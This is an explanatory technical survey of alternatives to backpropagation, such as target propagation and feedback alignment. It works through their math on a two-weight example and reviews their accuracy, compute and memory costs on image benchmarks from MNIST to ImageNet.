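# How Alternatives to Backpropagation Have Performed on Large Networks

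## How backpropagation works and what it means to train without it

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes how each weight in a neural network should change to reduce the network's error. Developers train every leading AI model with it. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that many cite Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description of the method. Several people then reinvented it independently before *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought it to wide attention.

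Researchers have long proposed replacements for backpropagation. The main ones are target propagation, feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, the forward-forward algorithm, predictive coding, and methods that perturb the weights at random and keep the changes that help. Most of them can train a small network on an easy task. It is much less clear how well they work on larger networks and harder tasks, and what their record implies about the chance that somebody will train transformative AI (AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution) without backpropagation. That record needs careful reading, partly because several methods called "backpropagation-free" still use some backpropagation.

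### Layers, weights and the gradient

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. In the notation of Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers computes

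$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \sigma(a_l)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input, $W_l$ is the layer's table of weights, $b_l$ is a set of constants (biases), and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The values $h_l$ are the layer's activations, and the last layer's $a_L$ is the network's prediction.

A loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the right answer as a single number, $\mathcal{L}$. The gradient of the loss is a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, then repeats this on fresh data, often for hundreds of thousands of steps.

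The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out how much each weight contributed to the error. A weight in the first layer affects the loss only through all the later layers. Backpropagation handles this with the chain rule, starting at the output. The error signal at layer $l$, written $\delta_l$, is the rate at which the loss changes with $a_l$. At the output, it comes directly from the loss function. If the loss is half the squared error, the signal there is the prediction minus the target.

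Now suppose that $\delta_{l+1}$ is already known. A small change in $a_l$ changes $h_l$ by $\sigma'(a_l)$ times as much, and $h_l$ can reach the loss only through the weights $W_{l+1}$. It follows that

$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \sigma'(a_l), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $\top$ means that the table of weights has its rows and columns swapped. In words, each neuron collects the errors of the neurons it feeds, in proportion to the strength of each connection. The gradient for a single weight is then the error at its receiving end times the activation at its sending end. The computer applies the first formula layer by layer from the top of the network to the bottom, and the second formula gives the weight gradients along the way.

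### A chain with two weights

The smallest network with anything to propagate backward is a chain of two weights, with no biases or nonlinear function. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

On the forward pass, the hidden value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The loss is 0.5. On the backward pass, the error at the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient for the second weight is that error times the hidden value, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The error at the hidden value is the output error times the second weight, −1 × 2 = −2. The gradient for the first weight is this error times the input, −2 × 1 = −2.

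Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the first weight's gradient is four times as large as the second's. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 0.7 and 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.16.

### Why the gradient is cheap

A more obvious way to find a gradient is to nudge each weight and measure how the loss changes. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, a slope of −1.98, close to the true −2. Each weight needs its own nudge, so $n$ weights take $n+1$ evaluations of the network, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out, and the result is approximate. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, so a single update would take about 175 billion forward passes.

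Backpropagation computes the exact gradient, up to rounding, with a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass. It is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which applies the same backward chain rule to any computer program that outputs a single number. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts the multiple below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a looser figure of 4 to 5. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation to Phil Wolfe and gives its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. Backpropagation saves computation by working out each neuron's error signal once and reusing it for every weight that feeds the neuron.

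*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the computation needed to train a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations. This estimate leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which is small as long as the text is much shorter than 12 times the width of the network.

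Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, split the total into three equal parts of $2ND$: the forward pass, carrying errors backward, and turning errors and activations into weight updates. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> for each part.

This split limits how much compute many of the alternatives can save. A method that replaces only the backward transport of errors still has to run the network forward and update the weights. At best it reduces training compute from $6ND$ to $4ND$, a saving of one third, and it gives up the exact gradient. If the worse updates mean that training needs 50% more tokens to reach the same loss, the method saves no compute.

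### Weight transport, backward locking and memory

People who want to replace backpropagation have three main complaints about it, and all three are visible in the two-weight chain.

The error at the hidden value was −1 × 2, where 2 is the weight that also carried the signal forward. This need for the backward path to use the same weights as the forward path is called weight transport. It is a problem in a brain, where the two pathways would be physically separate connections, and Filipovich and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg for this problem. On a digital chip it hardly matters, since the processor can read one stored table of weights in either direction. It can matter on analog or optical hardware, where the weights are properties of a physical device.

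The first weight also had to wait, because its gradient depends on an error that must first pass through the second weight. In a network of 96 layers, the bottom layer waits for the other 95. Under this constraint, called backward locking, no layer can update until all later layers have finished their backward computation. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, distinguished it from the milder update locking, under which a layer must wait for the later layers to run forward but not backward. They pointed out that target propagation leaves both locks in place, because it generates its targets one layer at a time from the top. Sending the final loss directly to every layer removes backward locking but not update locking, since the loss does not exist until the forward pass is over.

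The third complaint is about memory. The gradient for the second weight used the hidden value 0.5, so the computer had to keep that value from the forward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for how much a transformer must keep. For sequence length $s$, batch size $b$, width $h$ and $a$ attention heads, each layer stores about

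$$s\,b\,h\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes}$$

With GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, 96 heads, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens), the activations stored during training take up about 2.9 gigabytes per layer for a single sequence, or 275 gigabytes for the whole network. Korthikanti and colleagues ran their tests on A100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Running the network without training it needs almost none of the activation memory, because the network can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

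Besides activations, training has to store the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the Adam optimizer (a popular refinement of gradient descent) keeps for each weight. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the memory for these at 12 bytes per parameter or more. That is 840 gigabytes for a model of 70 billion parameters. This amount doesn't depend on the batch size, whereas activation memory grows in proportion to it.

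Engineers have found ways to reduce the memory that backpropagation needs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, stored activations only at intervals and recomputed the rest during the backward pass. This takes one extra forward pass, but memory then grows only with the square root of the depth. The method cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 gigabytes to 7. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation adds 30 to 40% to the running time of large transformers. Recomputing only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but are quick to calculate saved 70% of GPT-3's activation memory for 2.7% more operations. A method meant to save memory therefore has to beat backpropagation with recomputation, which is a much harder baseline than standard backpropagation.

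### The biologist's reasons and the engineer's

Two groups want a replacement for backpropagation, for different reasons. Neuroscientists want one because the brain does not appear able to run the algorithm. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) lists the obstacles. A synapse changes according to local signals, but backpropagation makes its change depend on everything downstream. Backpropagation also needs two-way connections with matching strengths. Such connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would predict but are not always present, and where they exist, it is unclear how their strengths would come to match. Real neurons also communicate in discrete spikes, for which the derivative in the formula has no obvious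 meaning. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) adds that by the time an error arrives, the activity it refers to may have passed.

None of this has ruled out backpropagation in the brain. Neurons in humans, monkeys, mice and birds respond to mismatches between what the animal expects and what it gets. Starting from this observation, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) built a model of cortical circuits, with separate error neurons, whose behavior approximates backpropagation (*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*). The goal of this line of research is a biologically possible mechanism that computes nearly the same thing as backpropagation, and it need not be any faster.

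That result alone is of no use to an engineer. Engineers care about memory, backward locking (which limits how many machines can work at once), and perhaps new kinds of hardware on which a backward pass is awkward. Weight transport matters mostly to biologists. A learning rule that needs 50 settling steps for every image could be a good theory of the cortex but impractical for training a language model. The odds that anyone will train transformative AI without backpropagation depend on the engineer's standard, though much of the literature aimed to meet the biologist's.

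The engineer's standard has its own bias. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found that the largest-scale demonstrations mostly used backpropagation or its close relatives. They attribute this partly to today's accelerators, which are good at the large, dense, batched matrix operations that suit backpropagation and poor at the sparse local updates that some alternatives would use.

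### What the alternatives discard

The alternatives are easiest to keep apart by asking which piece of backpropagation each one throws away.

| What the method discards | Main examples | What still drives learning | Complaints it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backward weights | Feedback alignment, target propagation | An error or target that travels back one layer at a time | Weight transport |
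| The layer-by-layer backward path | Direct feedback alignment | The output error, sent straight to every layer | Weight transport, backward locking |
| Any global error signal | Forward-forward, other local objectives | A separate loss inside each layer or block | Both of these, and much of the activation memory |
| All derivatives | Random perturbations, evolution strategies | The final loss, measured on forward passes | All three |

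Direct feedback alignment still has the memory problem, because each layer must store its activations until the output error is computed. *Deep Supervised Learning Using Local Errors* raises this objection to feedback methods in general and proposes giving each layer its own loss. Each loss trains only its own layer or block, so no error signal has to come back from the output. However, a layer can do well on its own loss and still produce activations that are of little use to the layers above.

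Backpropagation computes a derivative for every weight, while a perturbation method uses no derivatives and gets only one number from each forward pass, the loss, which depends on all the weights together. Forward-mode differentiation is an intermediate option that computes the exact slope of the loss in one chosen direction, without a backward pass. Computing the full gradient this way takes as many passes as there are weights, and Lin and colleagues note that estimates from random directions tend to be very noisy.

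Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation do not fit neatly into the table. Instead of running a separate backward pass, they let the network settle toward a balanced state and read the errors from that state. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) groups both with target propagation, as methods that approximate the true gradient under particular conditions. It also describes the Kolen-Pollack method and weight mirrors, which gradually bring separate backward weights into agreement with the forward ones. These two techniques answer the objection about weight transport, which makes them interesting to biologists, but they end up at the ordinary gradient and help little with locking or memory.

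Many large experiments combine backpropagation with an alternative. In block-wise backpropagation, the experimenter divides the network into groups of layers, runs ordinary backpropagation inside each group, and uses another method to carry the signal between groups. Filipovich and colleagues did this with transformers, treating each attention-plus-feedforward block as one group. The blocks can then update independently, but weight transport and backward locking remain inside each block, and the backward computation there still takes compute. Filipovich and colleagues left that compute out of their comparison, which favored the alternative.

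The size of the groups greatly affects accuracy. Lin and colleagues used direct feedback alignment to train a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image test. The network reached 72.7% accuracy when divided into 4 groups and 60.6% when divided into 16, their layer-wise setting. Backpropagation through the whole network reached 92.2%. With a single group, the method is the same as backpropagation, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows where the network was divided.

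### The ladder of tests

Researchers have tried these methods on a fairly standard series of tasks. In all of the image tasks, the network has to name what is in a picture.

| Test | Training images | Image size in pixels | Classes | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 28 × 28, gray | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, color | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, color | 100 | 1% |
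| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 64 × 64, color | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 1.28 million | 32 × 32, color | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Full ImageNet | 1.28 million | usually 224 × 224, color | 1,000 | 0.1% |

MNIST is a weak test of credit assignment because a classifier with no hidden layers gets about nine digits in ten right. A learning rule can therefore do well on it while barely training the deeper layers. The version of ImageNet with shrunken images comes before full ImageNet in the sequence of tests, even though the images lose so much detail that even networks trained with backpropagation score lower on them. It comes first because it needs far less computing and a method can pass it without training the larger networks that full ImageNet requires.

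Language modelling is the most demanding of these tasks. The network reads text and predicts the next token from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and training sets contain billions of tokens or more. It is also the task closest to how developers build today's leading AI models, so its results are the most relevant to the forecast.

Performance on images is measured by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first guess is correct. This figure means little without a backpropagation baseline from the same paper. Lin and colleagues found that backpropagation scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, 91.0% with a larger one (AlexNet), and 92.2% with the 32-layer network. An accuracy of 85% would therefore be excellent for a new method on the small network but poor on the 32-layer one.

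The basic measure for language is the loss per token, which many papers convert to perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss; lower is better for both. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between a method's update and the one the true gradient would give. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the two-weight chain, raising both weights by equal amounts has an alignment of 0.86 with the true descent direction. An update with any positive alignment lowers the loss if the step is small enough, which is why even very crude feedback can work. Low alignment usually means slow or poor learning, but alignment is more useful for diagnosing a method than for scoring it.

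The compute exponent is the most informative measure of how a training method scales. To estimate it, researchers train models of several sizes and fit a power law relating loss to training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.05 for transformers trained to make the best use of compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss at that rate takes about a million times the compute. With an exponent of −0.025, it would take about a trillion times, so a method that trails only slightly on small models can fall far behind on large ones.

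## Target propagation and the 2018 ImageNet test

Target propagation sends targets backward through the network, giving each neuron a value that its activation should have had, and trains the neuron's incoming weights to produce that value. Backpropagation instead gives each neuron the rate at which the loss changes with its activation. *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (Meulemans et al., 2020) credits Yann LeCun with introducing the idea in 1986 and Yoshua Bengio with proposing the version with learned inverses in 2014. In 2018, target propagation did very badly in the first serious ImageNet test of any of these alternatives to backpropagation.

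### How a layer gets its target

A training step begins with an ordinary forward pass. The output layer's target is either the right answer itself or the current output moved a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Every lower layer then gets its target from the layer above. A function $g_{l+1}$, with weights of its own, approximately undoes the computation of layer $l+1$. Applying it to the target for layer $l+1$ gives the activations that layer $l$ should have had:

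$$\hat{h}_l = g_{l+1}(\hat{h}_{l+1})$$

Each layer then takes a gradient step to reduce the squared distance between its activations $h_l$ and its target $\hat{h}_l$, with the target held constant. This step needs derivatives only within that layer.

The network also has to learn the inverses. For each layer, the training program adds a little noise to the activations, runs them forward through the next layer and back through $g$, and adjusts the feedback weights in $g$ to bring the result closer to the noisy activations. The noise makes the inverse usable near real activations, where the targets lie. The feedback weights are separate from the forward weights, so the method doesn't use weight transport.

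In the two-weight chain from the previous section, the hidden value was 0.5, the second weight was 2, and the output was 1 when it should have been 2. The exact inverse of multiplying by the second weight is dividing by 2, so the target output of 2 gives a hidden target of 1. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 1 would bring the hidden value to its target and make the output 2.

A learned inverse is never exact. Suppose that it divides by 2 and then adds 0.3. The hidden target is now 1.3, which is too high. Worse, if the output had already been right, the hidden target would still have been 0.3 above the hidden value, and training would have spoiled a correct network. *Difference Target Propagation* (2014) introduced a correction for this:

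$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + g_{l+1}(\hat{h}_{l+1}) - g_{l+1}(h_{l+1})$$

The target is now the layer's activation, plus the inverse of the target above, minus the inverse of the activation above. In the example this gives 0.5 + 1.3 − 0.8 = 1, which is correct. The constant error cancels because it is in both inverses. If the next layer is already on target, the layer's activation stays the same. The correction does not fully fix an inverse with the wrong slope. If the inverse divided by 4, the corrected target would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, only half the change needed.

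Classifiers pose a further difficulty because the correct output for every picture of a dog is the same list of numbers, with a 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. Plain target propagation turns that list into identical targets for all dog pictures, in every layer, however different the pictures look. The difference correction helps, since it starts from the activations of the particular picture, but an inverse that has to reconstruct 1,000 activations from 10 outputs will still be poor. *Difference Target Propagation* avoided the problem by computing the last hidden layer's target from the ordinary gradient. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues pointed out in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) that the method therefore still used backpropagation through one layer.

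### The test

Bartunov and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, tested whether learning rules that might work in a brain could also learn tasks that need deep networks. They tried difference target propagation as published and a simplified version that removes the gradient at the top and starts from the correct label. A third version adds 512 extra outputs, fixed random features of the last hidden layer, to give the top inverse more information. For each version, they trained the forward and feedback weights either in parallel or in alternating epochs (passes through the training data). They also tested direct feedback alignment and ordinary feedback alignment, which carries errors back through fixed random weights.

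The networks were either fully connected or locally connected. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. In a locally connected network, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of that layer. The convolutional networks that engineers use for images are also locally connected, but they apply the same weights at every patch. Bartunov and colleagues ruled out this weight sharing because there is no evidence that distant neurons in a brain keep their weights equal. Networks without weight sharing are larger and slower to train, and they are less accurate even with backpropagation, so the researchers also trained an ordinary convolutional network for comparison.

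If anything, the set-up favored target propagation. The experimenters searched by hand for network designs that suited it, then used the same designs for the other methods. For each method, they separately tried 60 random settings of the learning rates and similar options. They also replaced pooling layers, which merge neighboring activations, because target propagation worked poorly with them. The table gives test accuracies, converted from the error rates reported by Bartunov and colleagues.

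| Method | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, locally connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, locally connected | ImageNet, locally connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation, parallel | 97.1% | 98.5% | 40.9% | 60.5% | 1.7% |
| Difference target propagation, alternating | 98.2% | 98.5% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.6% |
| Simplified version, parallel | 96.5% | 98.0% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 0.7% |
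| Simplified version, alternating | 97.7% | 98.1% | 45.7% | 54.3% | not reported |
| Simplified with extra outputs, parallel | 97.1% | 98.1% | 52.9% | 60.0% | not reported |
| Simplified with extra outputs, alternating | 98.1% | 98.1% | 54.6% | 59.8% | not reported |
| Feedback alignment | 98.2% | 98.7% | 58.0% | 62.6% | 6.9% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 97.3% | 98.0% | 52.2% | 55.6% | ran out of memory |
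| Backpropagation | 98.5% | 98.8% | 58.7% | 67.6% | 28.6% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | – | 99.0% | – | 68.1% | 36.1% |

On MNIST, every method is within about two points of backpropagation, but this reveals little for the reasons given in the previous section. The CIFAR-10 columns are more informative. In the fully connected network, the best target propagation variant trails backpropagation by one point. Switching to the locally connected network improves backpropagation's result by nine points and target propagation's by only three. Testing only fully connected networks would have made the two methods look nearly equal, because the network was too poor for backpropagation's advantage to appear.

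On the locally connected CIFAR-10 network, backpropagation classified over 99% of the training images correctly, and difference target propagation only about 71%. This poor fit to the training data points to a problem with credit assignment rather than overfitting. More elaborate inverses, with wider fields of view or full connections, did not help much.

On ImageNet, target propagation barely learned. Its best variant reached 1.7% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing and 28.6% for backpropagation in the same network. Alternating training did worse than parallel training, although it had usually done better on the smaller tasks. Feedback alignment was four times as accurate as target propagation but only a quarter as accurate as backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment needs separate weights from the output to every neuron in the network, and these did not fit on a graphics chip with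 16 gigabytes of memory.

Two of the paper's three reviewers at NIPS 2018, where it was published, questioned the length of training. Every method got 500 epochs, and on the locally connected CIFAR-10 network the test error for difference target propagation was still falling at the end. One reviewer thought the results might not be conclusive. This is a fair objection to the seven-point gap on CIFAR-10, but it is hard to believe that longer training would close the ImageNet gap of 1.7% against 28.6%, though better tuning might have narrowed it. Bartunov and colleagues claimed that target propagation does not work on ImageNet out of the box, but thought it premature to conclude that it could not work there.

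### Why the targets go wrong

Most layers lose information. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs maps many different inputs to the same output, so no inverse can reliably recover the original input from the output alone. A learned inverse produces a compromise between the possible inputs, and the inverse of the layer below takes that compromise as its input. If each inverse turned the signal by 30 degrees in an unrelated direction, for example, the signal's cosine similarity to the correct one would be 0.87 after one layer, about 0.49 after five and about 0.24 after ten.

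There is a deeper problem, because even perfect inverses would not deliver the gradient. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which the outputs change when the activations of layer $l$ change, and let $e$ be the error at the output. Backpropagation gives layer $l$ the signal $J^{\top}e$. Meulemans and colleagues showed that target propagation in an invertible network, with a small step size $\eta$ at the output, changes the layer's activations by approximately

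$$\hat{h}_l - h_l \approx -\eta\, J^{-1} e$$

Target propagation uses an inverse where backpropagation uses the transpose of the weights. For example, two hidden neurons might each feed a separate output, one through a weight of 2 and the other through a weight of 0.5, with both outputs too low by 1. Following the gradient would raise the hidden values in the proportion 2 to 0.5, since the first neuron has more effect on its output. The inverse raises them by 0.5 and 2, because the weakly connected neuron must change more to correct its output. The cosine similarity between these two signals is only 0.47.

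The inverse signal is the step given by the Gauss-Newton method, a classical technique for least-squares problems that uses curvature information and often needs fewer steps than gradient descent. Target propagation therefore takes a Gauss-Newton step to choose its targets and an ordinary gradient step to move the weights toward them. *Trust Your Targets* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this result, nearly all of which practical networks break: tiny steps, a squared-error loss, an update to one layer only, strictly invertible layers, and one training example at a time.

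When layers are not invertible, difference target propagation no longer produces the Gauss-Newton step either. The best substitute for an inverse is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest change in the activations that produces the desired change in the output. But the pseudo-inverse of several layers together is generally not the product of each layer's pseudo-inverse, so inverses trained one layer at a time don't combine into the correct one. Meulemans and colleagues found that a substantial part of the resulting weight updates had no effect on the network's output.

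They addressed this by training each inverse on a loop that runs up to the output and back. In the most successful design, feedback connections ran directly from the output to every hidden layer. To test how well the training signal reached the first hidden layer, they froze all the other forward weights and trained on MNIST. Backpropagation reached 95.6% accuracy, the original difference target propagation 89.4%, and the new variants between 93.6% and 94.9%. When all the weights were trained, a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 reached 54.4% with backpropagation, 48.3% with the original method and 49.6% with the best new one.

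On a small convolutional network, the direct-feedback variant scored 76.0%, slightly above backpropagation's 75.6%. Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets*, retested both methods on a network with the same layers, tuning each method separately. Backpropagation rose to 86.3% with a different nonlinear function, while the 2020 variant kept its original function and scored 76.3%.

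### Two repairs and what they cost

Ernoult and colleagues gave up on inverses. They kept the difference formula but trained the feedback functions to imitate the transpose that backpropagation uses. For a linear layer with forward weights $W$ and feedback weights $B$, the training adds random noise $\epsilon$ below the layer and separate noise $\eta$ above it, and lowers the average of

$$-\epsilon^{\top} B W \epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\|B\eta\|^2$$

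The first term favors feedback that returns the noise in its original direction, and the second keeps the feedback weights small. With noise of unit variance, the average has its minimum at exactly $B = W^{\top}$. The layer therefore learns the transpose from its response to noise, without copying any weights. In a test on a small convolutional network with fixed forward weights, the resulting updates were within about 35 degrees of the true gradient in every layer, an alignment of at least 0.82. With the 2020 method, the updates in some layers were as far as 79 degrees from the gradient, an alignment of 0.19.

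The new method also raised accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 network, from the 2020 method's 76.3% to 85.3%, compared with 86.3% for backpropagation. Part of this gain may come from the nonlinear function, which the backpropagation network also used. A six-layer convolutional network reached 89.4% with the new method and 89.1% with backpropagation. On ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, the same design reached 36.8% and 37.5% respectively, from a single run of each method. These networks trained for 90 epochs, compared with 500 in the 2018 test. This suggests that bad targets did more harm in 2018 than short training, although the newer networks also had weight sharing and pooling.

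The method needs extra feedback training to closely match the ordinary gradient without weight transport. For every batch of ImageNet images, the program updated the feedback weights 25 to 60 times per layer, or 185 times across the five layers that had them. Each update runs the layer forward and its feedback function backward at least once. A complete backpropagation step takes about three such runs per layer, so by a rough count the method multiplies training compute by more than ten. Ernoult and colleagues acknowledged the longer running times and suggested training the feedback of all layers in parallel. That would shorten training without reducing the number of operations, and backward locking would remain.

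The other repair changes the network. An orthogonal table of weights rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Its inverse equals its transpose, so target propagation with exact inverses can follow the gradient. Gradient-adjusted incremental target propagation therefore starts with orthogonal weights and adds a penalty that keeps them close to orthogonal during training. It also moves each target a tiny distance from the activation, scaled by the square of the nonlinear function's slope.

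Dalm, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-adjusted Incremental Target Propagation Provides Effective Credit Assignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the original form of this method failed in deeper networks even though its inverses were exact. With three hidden layers, it reached 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.2% for backpropagation. With six, it reached only 14.8%, compared with 52.5% for backpropagation. As the gap between target and activation passed down through the layers, it could become so small that rounding errors overwhelmed it, or too large for the approximation to hold. Resetting the gap to a fixed size at every layer raised accuracy with six hidden layers to 52.0%.

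They then trained a network with seven convolutional layers on full ImageNet. They published only top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right answer was among the network's first five guesses), so the result can't be compared directly with the top-1 figures above. Their method reached 26.5%, backpropagation 26.4% and feedback alignment 0.8%. Their method's updates were about 10 degrees from the gradient on average and a little over 20 degrees in the first layer.

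This is the best result for the target propagation family on full-size images, but the baseline was weak. Backpropagation had reached a top-5 accuracy of 50.9% in the 2018 test, even without weight sharing. Dalm and colleagues had halved the number of filters to save memory and used none of the usual protections against overfitting. The two methods had equal test scores, but backpropagation fitted the training data better. Its top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet training images was 52.7%, against 46.6% for the alternative, and in the shallow CIFAR-10 network the top-1 figures were 92.4% and 64.9%. Backpropagation fitted the training data faster and then lost the benefit to overfitting. A large language model is trained on most of its data only once or a few times, so overfitting would probably do much less to offset backpropagation's faster learning.

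The architectural constraints are also severe. Every layer must be square, so a convolution needs as many output channels as its filter has inputs. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs and therefore needs 576 output channels, and the network must keep the channels it does not pass on in memory until the backward phase. The network cannot use max-pooling or any nonlinear function that discards information, such as the popular ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Dalm and colleagues said their implementation was significantly slower than backpropagation.

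Computing the inverses directly instead of learning them is also slow. *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021) found that each iteration took about 13 times as long this way as with backpropagation, though part of the difference came from backpropagation's highly optimized code.

### Target propagation in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no target propagation result from 2025 or 2026 on ImageNet, or on a transformer of any size. Work on the method continues on other problems. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to networks that learn a series of tasks. It calculates targets with the Kalman update, a formula from signal tracking that contains the transpose of each layer's derivatives. The calculation therefore reuses the forward weights, which learned inverses were meant to avoid.

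Castiglione and colleagues built on the link with Gauss-Newton by having each layer reach its target instead of taking one step toward it. Their method solves a small optimization problem in every layer, in parallel, and measures the distance to the target by its effect on the output. On MNIST, a fully connected network needed about 4 rounds to get below 5% error, while backpropagation with the Adam optimizer needed about 7,300 steps. Each round takes as much computation as 201 backward passes, so the method needed the equivalent of about 740 passes against Adam's 7,300. KFAC, an older method that adds curvature information to backpropagation, needed only 467. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the new method beat KFAC by about a factor of two. Final accuracy on MNIST was 98.1%, the same as with Adam.

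Those are good results for an optimizer, but the method still needs backpropagation. Every round begins with a full backward pass, and the solver then computes up to 100 more products with the network's derivatives in each direction.

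## Feedback alignment: replacing the backward weights

Feedback alignment keeps backpropagation's backward pass and changes only the weights that carry the errors. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced each layer's transposed forward weights with random numbers that stay fixed throughout training. The error signal at layer $l$ becomes

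$$\delta_l = (B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

where $B_{l+1}$ is the table of feedback weights, which has the same shape as $W_{l+1}^{\top}$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The last layer even gets its exact gradient, because its error comes straight from the loss function. Every layer below it gets an error that has passed through at least one random table.

Networks can learn from these errors because the forward weights gradually come to resemble the random feedback weights. This brings the error signal they carry backward closer to the true one.

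### A random feedback weight in the two-weight chain

The two-weight chain had weights of 0.5 and 2, an input of 1 and a target of 2, and backpropagation gave the first weight a gradient of −1 × 2 = −2. If a feedback weight of 1 replaces the 2 in the backward pass, the gradient is −1 × 1 = −1, which has the right sign but half the right size. Training in small steps then brings the weights to about 0.88 and 2.27, whose product matches the target of 2.

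With a feedback weight of −1, the first weight's gradient becomes +1, so gradient descent lowers the weight when it should raise it, and the output moves away from the target. Once the first weight is negative, the hidden value is negative too. The output is still too low, so the second weight's gradient, which is exact, lowers that weight. Eventually the second weight also turns negative, and from then on the feedback weight has the correct sign. Training ends with weights of about −2.43 and −0.82, whose product is again 2. Before then, the output falls to about −1.7 and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 6.8.

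Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, derived a conservation law that accounts for the change of sign. For the chain, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, feedback weight $b$ and very small steps, it reads

$$b\,w_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_1^2 = \text{constant}$$

With a feedback weight of −1, the constant is −2.125. The law holds because each step changes $w_1$ in proportion to $b$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $w_1$, so the feedback weight affects $w_2$ through $w_1$. As $w_1$ grows in magnitude, $b\,w_2$ must rise, and eventually $b$ and $w_2$ have the same sign.

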